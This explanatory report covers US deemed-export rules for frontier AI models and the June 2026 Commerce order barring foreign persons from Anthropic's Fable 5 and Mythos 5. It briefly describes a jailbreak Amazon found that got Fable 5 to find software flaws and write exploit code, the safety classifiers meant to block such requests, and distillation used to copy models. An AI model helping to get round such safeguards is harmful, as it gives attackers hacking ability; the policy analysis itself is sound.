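# Access Controls on Frontier AI Models and Foreign-National Workforces

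## Deemed exports, AI models and the foreign staff who work on them

An engineer from China works for a technology company in San Francisco on an H-1B visa, which lets US employers hire foreigners for specialized jobs. She opens a file that describes how to manufacture an advanced computer chip. The file stays on a server in California, but under US law the company has exported the technology to China, and it has committed a violation if it didn't first get a license from the Commerce Department. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance applies the term whenever someone in the United States shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign person there.

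Defense contractors, chip makers, aerospace firms and research universities have organized their work around this rule for decades. AI companies had less reason to think about it until recently, although they recruit heavily abroad.

### The rules and the offices that run them

An export is ordinarily a shipment out of the country or a design emailed abroad. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the two sets of US rules that govern exports of sensitive technology. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes them and decides license applications. The State Department runs the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data.

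A license is government permission for a named export, often with conditions attached. Whether an export needs one depends mostly on what the item is and where it is going. BIS lists sensitive items under numbered entries in its Commerce Control List, and the State Department keeps a separate Munitions List for arms. The engineer's chip file needed a license because the Commerce list covers that kind of manufacturing technology and the destination was China.

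Many items fall under the EAR without appearing on the list, including model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Most unlisted items need no license, but BIS can still require one because of who will receive the item or what they will do with it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given the weights of some advanced models their own entry on the list, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. A foreign engineer at an AI company could therefore need a license to read technical information about a chip but not to work with the model that runs on it.

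A release triggers the deemed export rule. The University of Oregon's *Export Controls Definitions*, written for its own researchers, says a release usually happens when a foreign person reads plans or specifications, hears about them in conversation, or learns a technique by practicing it under someone who knows it. Even an explanation in a hallway can count as a release. For software, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers execute.

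When the London office of an American company shows controlled US technology to an Indian engineer on its staff, the release is a deemed reexport to India under the EAR. The engineer is a third-country national, a citizen of neither Britain nor the United States. The ITAR also control releases to foreign persons, but they determine each person's country differently.

### Who and what falls outside

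If a colleague of the engineer also comes from China but holds a green card, he can open the same chip file without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempt US citizens, lawful permanent residents and "protected persons", a category that includes refugees and people with political asylum. Everyone else in the country is a foreign person, including students, visiting scholars, tourists, diplomats and workers on temporary visas. A company incorporated outside the United States is also a foreign person.

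Whether the deemed export rule covers someone depends on their immigration status, so birthplace alone does not put anyone under it. The rule covers a person who has lived in California for twelve years on temporary visas, but not a refugee who received protection last month. An employee who gets a green card stops being a foreign person that day.

Some information is exempt no matter who receives it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, excludes published technology and software, meaning those available to the public without limits on further distribution. Posting them on an open website counts as publication, as does sending a manuscript to co-authors, reviewers or conference organizers with the intention that its contents become public if they accept it. By this definition, a model whose weights anyone may download and redistribute should fall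 outside the EAR, while a model that stays on its developer's servers does not qualify for this exemption. Part 734 also exempts what academic institutions teach in catalog courses and the content of open patent applications.

Universities depend on a separate exclusion for fundamental research. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor may check a draft for its own secrets or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, but not if the sponsor has the right to suppress the results. It covers only what comes out of the research, so if a chip company gives a university laboratory controlled designs, the laboratory still needs a license before a foreign student sees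 them.

The important provision for an AI company is a short note to the same section. Under it, results become subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary, even if the work looked like open science until then. A company can publish a paper on a new training method and discuss the paper with anyone, but the training code it holds back is subject to the EAR, and the leading US developers hold back a great deal.

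### What staff can reach inside an AI company

Employees of an AI company have access to its models at different depths, and the export question changes with the depth.

The deepest level of access, which only some of the staff need, is to the weights or the source code. Whoever has the weights can run the model anywhere, without the developer's permission or safeguards. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whom the Harvard Law Review essay quotes, calls them "the actual technology item itself", and the essay accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release. Giving someone source code is more clearly a release, since the rule names it.

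Far more people use unreleased models without touching their weights, such as engineers who write code with a model months before customers see it. A 2026 essay, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argues that a model's answer can itself be controlled technology, depending on its content, and that the risk is higher with internal models because they are usually more capable and less constrained than the public versions. The clearest example is a pre-release safety test. To find out whether its model would help build a chemical weapon, a company has to ask it, and a good enough answer could be a release to the tester. The company cannot always tell beforehand whether such an answer would fall under the EAR or the ITAR. The essay also says that most employees will never need to generate anything controlled, so the concern applies mainly to those who run weapons and hacking evaluations.

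Staff use the released model by remote access, as customers do, through a website or programming interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends a prompt and receives a reply, and lawyers dispute whether that exchange releases anything. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company shut both models off for every user.

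### How much of the workforce is foreign

Just Security's essay relies on a finding by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. CSET took the 100 US-based researchers with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines the two. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. Fifty came from China and 14 from India. Of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group, 87 percent still had a US affiliation in September 2022.

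Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and about 74 percent had held university posts while publishing. Many who arrived decades ago have presumably become citizens and so are no longer subject to the deemed export rule.

Newer counts track researchers who publish at NeurIPS, the most prominent AI research conference, and use the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report on a sample of 675 authors from 2019. The Economist traced almost 4,000 authors from 600 randomly chosen papers at the 2025 conference. The largest count, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* of September 2026, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China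 finds*, reports that Carnegie's career histories came from OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details.

| | 2019 (Sheehan and Zhuang) | 2025 (The Economist) | 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a Chinese first degree | 29% | about 50% | 57% |
| All authors working in the US | 59% | 32% | 34% |
| China-educated authors working in China | 37% | 68% | 69% |
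| China-educated authors working in the US | 56% | about 22% (calculated) | at most 31% (calculated) |
| US-based authors with a Chinese first degree | 27% | about 35% | up 4 points since 2022 |

The 22 percent follows from The Economist's other numbers. If 35 percent of the US-based authors studied in China, and US-based authors are 32 percent of the total, then about 11 percent of all authors studied in China and work in the United States. That is about 22 percent of the China-educated authors, who make up 50 percent of the total. Carnegie's upper limit counts everyone who did not stay in China, including those who went to Singapore or Europe.

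American institutions now attract a much smaller part of the Chinese-trained pool than they did in 2019, yet they depend on it more because the pool has grown so quickly. It is less certain how far that dependence has risen since 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute figure of 38 percent for that year, which is higher than The Economist's for 2025, while Carnegie found a rise from its own baseline. Differences in sampling could explain the disagreement. A safe estimate of the Chinese-trained share of their researchers is about a third, perhaps somewhat more.

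Researchers who come to the United States from China tend to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 41 of them in companies. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries.

Conference authors are an imperfect guide to the staff of an AI company. The Economist points out that Chinese academics have stronger career reasons to present at NeurIPS, and that much American talent works in laboratories that publish little. A Chinese degree also does not show whether its holder now has a green card.

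Citizenship figures are scarcer. The Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) found that non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded in the United States. Most would start their first job as foreign persons unless they already held a green card or protected status.

No leading AI company publishes the number of foreign persons on its staff, so the evidence for named firms is partial:

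- **Anthropic:** Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports from government data that the company had 219 H-1B beneficiaries approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Some may since have left or become permanent residents, and the figure omits people on other visas.
- **OpenAI:** The Economist examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited on GPT-5, its 2025 model, and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The credits included marketing, design and leadership staff, which probably pulls the share below that of the researchers alone.
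- **Meta:** A leaked list of the first researchers in the company's "superintelligence lab" described half as being from China. Nobody has published their immigration status.

Anthropic warned in the October 2026 filing for its planned share sale that changes to immigration policy "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). A rule that kept foreign persons away from the company's best models would affect people it has already hired, without changing anyone's visa.

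The government has until now applied the deemed export rule mainly to blueprints, manufacturing know-how and source code, which a company can store separately and show only to certain people. An AI model is a tool that nearly everyone in the company uses, and often nearly everyone at its customers. It is still unclear how restricting access to such a tool by nationality would affect hiring, research and ordinary work. The best evidence comes from firms and universities that have spent decades applying for licenses, separating restricted projects and seeking exemptions for their foreign staff.

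## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic three times in June 2026 about its two newest models. On June 12 he forbade the company to give them to foreign persons without a license. On June 26 he exempted a list of organizations and their foreign staff, but only for one of the models, and on June 30 he withdrew the requirement. No customer, American or foreign, could use either model during the first two weeks of the order.

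### One model in two versions

Anthropic had introduced the first Mythos model in April but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 US technology and financial firms so that they could repair their own systems before attackers caught up. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more US software companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies, and that the administration approved another list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad.

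Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to the Washington Post. Other news accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

According to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), this quarrel led to the first threat of export controls, a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off the telecom firm without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's public release.

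On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to everyone. In Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. A weaker Claude model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still not get anything dangerous.

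Anthropic believed it had the government's consent. It told Axios that officials had explicitly approved the release, while a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had announced the date several times and the government did not object. Both accounts come from the company's side. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. According to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of that order.

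### The warning from Amazon

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 in the week of its launch. They found a way of prompting the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon reported this jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, to Anthropic.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and when the two spoke that day, Jassy said the hacking abilities of other companies' models also worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

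The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed its chief executive, Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to the company denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

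Anthropic did not take the models down by the deadline.

### The letter of June 12

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it now needs a license, without public rulemaking. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an individual license before any export, reexport or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story published by News Times. Lutnick explicitly included deemed exports and deemed reexports, explained how to apply, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

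The phrase "any destination" extended the license requirement to Americans abroad, and "foreign person" extended it to foreigners in the United States. According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick used the EAR's definition of a foreign person, which excludes permanent residents. Some early coverage missed this, including *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), which reported that only US citizens could use the models, even though a green-card holder in California needed no license.

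Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report based on a copy of Lutnick's letter (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Lutnick relied on an EAR provision about such users and on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, a power that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before. He gave very few facts, and did not mention Amazon's finding or explain how a foreign service would obtain the models. One customer later challenged the order in court, partly over the unsettled question of whether remote access is an export.

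### Why Americans lost access too

By about 10 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, but its other models stayed online. Anthropic said it did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A company can estimate where its users are from their network addresses, and Anthropic already barred access from within China. Citizenship is much harder to establish, since an Indian engineer in Ohio may use the same office network as American colleagues. Even a passport check would not be enough, because an Indian citizen may hold a green card. Anthropic also sells to businesses and may know little about the individual employees who log in. Anthropic said it would have had to sort hundreds of millions of people, and mistakes carried criminal penalties.

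Lutnick seems to have foreseen the result. Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga* reproduces a Wall Street Journal reporter's post in which Amodei told Lutnick that Friday, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The quotation rests on one newspaper's sources, but it fits the order of events, because officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone and turned to a rule about foreigners after the company declined. An official also said, in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Export controls do not ordinarily cover an American company's sales to Americans in the United States, so a ban on foreign users was one of the few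 quick ways to get the model off the market.

### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic said in its statement that night that the order covered its own foreign employees. Axios reported that the order affected the company immediately because many foreign-born workers needed the models. In its two public statements, Anthropic did not say whether its American employees kept internal access or whether it switched the models off for them too. Nor did it say how many people the order covered.

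Employees got little reliable information. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* retells a New York Times report based on internal messages. The 90-minute warning set off a rush to prepare customers for disruption. Management's explanation then changed several times. Some workers first heard that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and others later heard that someone had discovered a serious security vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Others wondered whether the order would disrupt the company's plan to go public. Nearly a week later, many still did not know the reason for the order.

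The best-known rumor was that Andrej Karpathy, a founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, could not use Anthropic's models because he was not American. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* repeats the rumor in its headline, but the article explains that he holds a green card and was exempt. It also describes the immigration status of other named employees, which Anthropic declined to confirm.

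A second false story was that Fable 5 had returned with nationality-based limits. The model was still offline on June 26, and it returned on July 1 for users worldwide. Corsummit (2026) reported that it came back on June 18 with controls based on nationality and identity checks for some users, and TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* repeated the claim about nationality-based limits.

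### The government's case and Anthropic's case

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI chief, gave the administration's account on X the day after the letter. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, and that the administration reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He denied that the controls were connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, after which the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

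Other officials also talked mainly about Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. Another told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway: "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." A source familiar with the government's thinking said the controls would never have been imposed if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. An official justified singling out one company by saying that no other model exceeded the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

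Anthropic said Amazon's method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic considered narrow jailbreaks unavoidable for any developer. It wrote that recalling a model over one would, if the same standard applied to every developer, "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it acted through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

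The public evidence favors Anthropic on the technical point. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic within two days, and the number of signatories later passed 150.

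However, much of this evidence came through Anthropic. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, which would be far more serious if true, but the government has published nothing to support this. The complaint about conduct is partly independent of the technical dispute, because Anthropic had spent months warning about Mythos and was now asking officials to accept, within an afternoon, its own judgment that a bypass was harmless.

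Neither argument explains why the order restricted access by nationality. An American criminal could have used Amazon's method as easily as a foreign criminal. The fear of foreign military intelligence does concern foreigners, and the law firm Mayer Brown found a factual basis for it in the models' reported abilities. But the firm's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to require a license for every foreign person in the world, whatever their country or purpose. Semafor's source gave another motive, saying officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

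### The letter of June 26

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on June 15, but the talks had stalled by the next day. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei then took a hands-off role to reduce friction, while co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials. Lutnick addressed his second letter to Brown. It came two weeks after the first, although Mayer Brown's note puts the gap at one week.

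Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter's provision that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations named in Annex A, to the foreign nationals who worked for them, or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos at the start of June, so many of the earlier partners, including the foreign ones, were still waiting for access.

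The table sets out who needed a license under the first two letters.

| | Mythos 5, June 12 to 26 | Mythos 5, June 26 to 30 | Fable 5, June 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens and green-card holders in the US | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's foreign national employees | Yes | No | Yes |
| Foreign national employees of Annex A organizations | Yes | No | Yes |
| All other foreign persons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

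Under these terms the government approved employers, so an Indian engineer could use Mythos 5 without individual review if her bank was listed, but not otherwise. This was practical for Mythos 5 because Anthropic already knew its users by organization, but there was no comparable list for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use.

Because Lutnick's letter left out Fable 5, for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could work with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a license for Fable 5, the version built to be safe for the public. Officials probably cared more about who would be using a model than about what it could do.

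Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements and change the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes him as saying that everything else in the first letter would "remain in effect until further notice".

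### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

On the same Friday, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners. It said it was limiting the release at the government's request, after previewing the model's abilities to officials. Bloomberg and Semafor describe the partners as government-approved. OpenAI used milder wording, saying it had "shared" their participation with the government. It called the arrangement a "short-term step" and expected to make the model broadly available within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. According to Axios, it also said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

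A request was apparently enough to make OpenAI limit its release, as no license requirement is publicly known. Two weeks earlier, its main competitor, Anthropic, had lost its best models in an evening, and a person familiar with that order had told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Limiting the release to a few chosen organizations also spared OpenAI from sorting users by citizenship, because everyone else was excluded, whether American or foreign.

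### The withdrawal of June 30

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them. In his letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarizes, he tied the decision to commitments from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. In a post on X reported by Fortune, he wrote that his department had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

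The change to the product was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained with the government's help. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

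The company also made promises about future models:

- Government partners will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
- Anthropic will notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for official testing.

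None of the published commitments mentions nationality, for customers or for staff.

Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, and foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, returned to the position they had been in on June 11. Anthropic announced that access to Mythos 5 was restored, but on June 30 it was still coordinating with the government about extending the model to the remaining Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The license requirement had ended, but the government still had a say in who could use Mythos 5.

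Anthropic has kept separate public and restricted versions. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Questions from Congress

While the models were still offline, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for a response by June 26. In their letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), they asked when officials first raised their concerns with the developer and whether officials gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether other available models had the same abilities, what standard the department would use to grant a license or lift the order, and who would decide.

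In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some questions about the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee (S&P Global, 2026). He said other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Anthropic says praised the company's safeguards.

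According to S&P Global's report on the hearing, Kessler did not give a standard that other developers could use to judge their own models. He expected the government to write more rules on releases of the most advanced models, but told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government now makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

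### Licenses and later letters

Nothing in Anthropic's statements, the reporting on the talks or Kessler's reported testimony indicates that Anthropic applied for an individual license or that BIS granted one. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for licenses in his first letter, then removed the requirement for some people in his second and for everyone in his third. BIS never had to decide whether a particular foreign employee could work with the technology, as it does for a chip designer or an aerospace engineer. The episode therefore provides no evidence of how long such a decision would take for an AI model or what conditions it would carry.

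No similar letter to another AI developer appears to have become public since June. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the government does not publish "is informed" letters, according to Just Security. The June 12 letter became known only because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained copies. S&P Global reported that when a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, he said developers had learned that BIS can restrict a model if they bypass the process in the June executive order.

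## When using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's June 12 order applied mostly to people who had no copy of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as extending technology-transfer laws to the "mere usage" of AI models. Whether the EAR allow this depends on whether the person receives the weights, use of the model before or after its release, or an answer that itself contains controlled information.

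If nothing has been exported, BIS has nothing to license, so lawyers have argued mainly about whether using a model exports anything at all.

### What counts as a release

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending an item out of the United States is an export whatever the recipient's citizenship, so a company that emails a controlled file to an American in Paris has exported it. Inside the country, an export occurs when a foreign person receives technology or source code.

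Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Inspecting an item is a release only if the inspection reveals technology or source code.

When BIS (2016) rewrote these definitions, it said that a brief look at a machine does not necessarily release the technology behind it. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Three commenters wanted the rule to say explicitly that the technology must be "actually" revealed, but BIS thought the text was already clear. The State Department adopted a similar approach for weapons data, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*. So if a foreign engineer's account can open a folder of controlled chip designs, the company has not released the designs until she opens it.

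Under BIS rules, the person who uses a password to take technology causes its release, so if hackers steal a company's technology, the company is not the exporter. But an employee who gives a colleague a password, knowing that this will lead to an unlicensed release, needs the same permission as for handing over the technology itself.

The deemed export rule does not cover object code, so a company can give a foreign employee in California the object code of a controlled program without making a deemed export. Sending the same object code to Canada is an export.

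### Weights and source code

Source code is the simplest case because the rule explicitly mentions it. An AI company that shows a foreign engineer its unpublished training code has released that code to her.

The rule does not mention weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export control law, but they fit the release test a little awkwardly. People learn little from reading billions of numbers on a screen, and a computer runs weights much as it runs object code. However, the EAR also cover "otherwise transferring" technology, and BIS kept those words in 2016 because a release is only one kind of transfer. Copying the weights to a foreign employee's computer gives the employee a working model, even if he cannot read the weights. The one time BIS listed weights, it listed them as technology, not software. A court would probably treat the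 copying as a deemed export, and sending weights to another country is an export on any reading.

BIS created that listing, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. A companion provision extended the control to weights that developers abroad produced with certain US-controlled computing equipment, including weights they had further trained or compressed, regardless of where they sent them.

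In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The rule's text stayed in the regulations, although many accounts call the announcement a rescission, and the official edition of April 2026 still contained the provision on weights made abroad. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the EAR therefore still had an entry for model weights, which the department had said it would not enforce. He relied on other provisions and named the models themselves. Mayer Brown says that if the models are the controlled item, this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

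BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a rule mainly about chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). No control list entry now covers model weights as such, so a company can usually give them to a foreign employee without a license, unless BIS has sent it a letter requiring one or the person's country or employer is under separate restrictions.

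A control on weights would restrict few people outside the developer, because the weights of a model like Fable 5 never leave the company's servers. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would restrict the developer's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers who could fix the problem that worried the government.

The deemed export rule could also affect staff at the cloud companies that rent servers to AI developers. In January 2011, BIS considered foreign network administrators who could see controlled technology that customers had stored with a cloud provider. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) reports that BIS decided the provider made no deemed export when such an administrator monitored the data, because the provider was not an "exporter". The blog's author, Clif Burns, thought this circular, since the point of a deemed export is that someone can make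 one without exporting anything in the ordinary sense. He also noted that BIS had not addressed the liability of the customer, the position an AI developer is in when it stores its weights on rented servers.

Encryption removes much of this risk. Since 2016, sending or storing unclassified technology or software has not counted as an export if it stays encrypted end to end to a sufficient standard, nobody outside the sender's and recipient's organizations gets the key, and the sender does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Access to the encrypted file is not a release either. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who can read its memory then could copy them.

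### Running an unreleased model inside the company

Most employees who use an unreleased model type prompts and read replies. An employee who cannot access the weights or code can use the model but has not learned how it works. Under BIS's 2016 explanation, her use should not count as a release of the model to her. Lutnick took the broader view in June by requiring a license for all of Anthropic's foreign staff, not only those who handled the weights.

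Employees also see material that customers do not, such as design documents, notes on training methods and test results. A confidential document that explains how to train the model is more clearly technology than the model's answer to a question about tax law. Showing that document to a foreign colleague is a release, although today it would rarely need a license.

Mayer Brown suggests two readings of the letter, with very different effects inside AI companies. On the broad reading, foreign employees could need licenses just for developing or maintaining AI systems, whether they work in San Francisco or London. On the narrow reading, BIS was worried about what these particular models could produce for an attacker and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. Only the broad reading would affect an engineer who uses an internal model to clean up a spreadsheet. The withdrawal in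 June left both readings open.

### Using a released model remotely

Long before AI chatbots, companies asked BIS about services much like remote access to a model, and its answers were against treating those services as exports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was then the only major US export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

In BIS (2009), an official told a company that its service, which rented out computing power over the internet, was not subject to the EAR because the company did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The company did not have to ask customers about their nationality. Sending them software subject to the EAR, or unpublished manuals or technical advice on using the service, would be an export.

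BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer to the case of an AI model, because customers used a complete program on the provider's servers without downloading it. BIS found "no export of software", and found that even certain foreign governments could use restricted encryption programs this way without a license. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context", and did not say when.

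In a 2016 rule, BIS confirmed that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions. They restrict work by Americans that supports certain weapons programs, and they forbid servicing an item connected with a violation.

These statements make a strong case that a foreign customer who uses Fable 5 receives a service and not the model. But the three opinions answered individual companies about particular facts, and under the EAR nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the regulations. The facts also differ from those in 2009, when the customer brought the data and chose the program, and the provider could not see what the customer was running. An AI developer supplies the model that writes the answer, and Anthropic's classifiers monitor each conversation.

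Lutnick did not explain in his letter why using a model exports it. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce would probably argue that access gives users a way to copy the model. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which someone sends it a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have used distillation to extract abilities from its models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) links the argument to the reported fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could distill it, although that report came from a single source.

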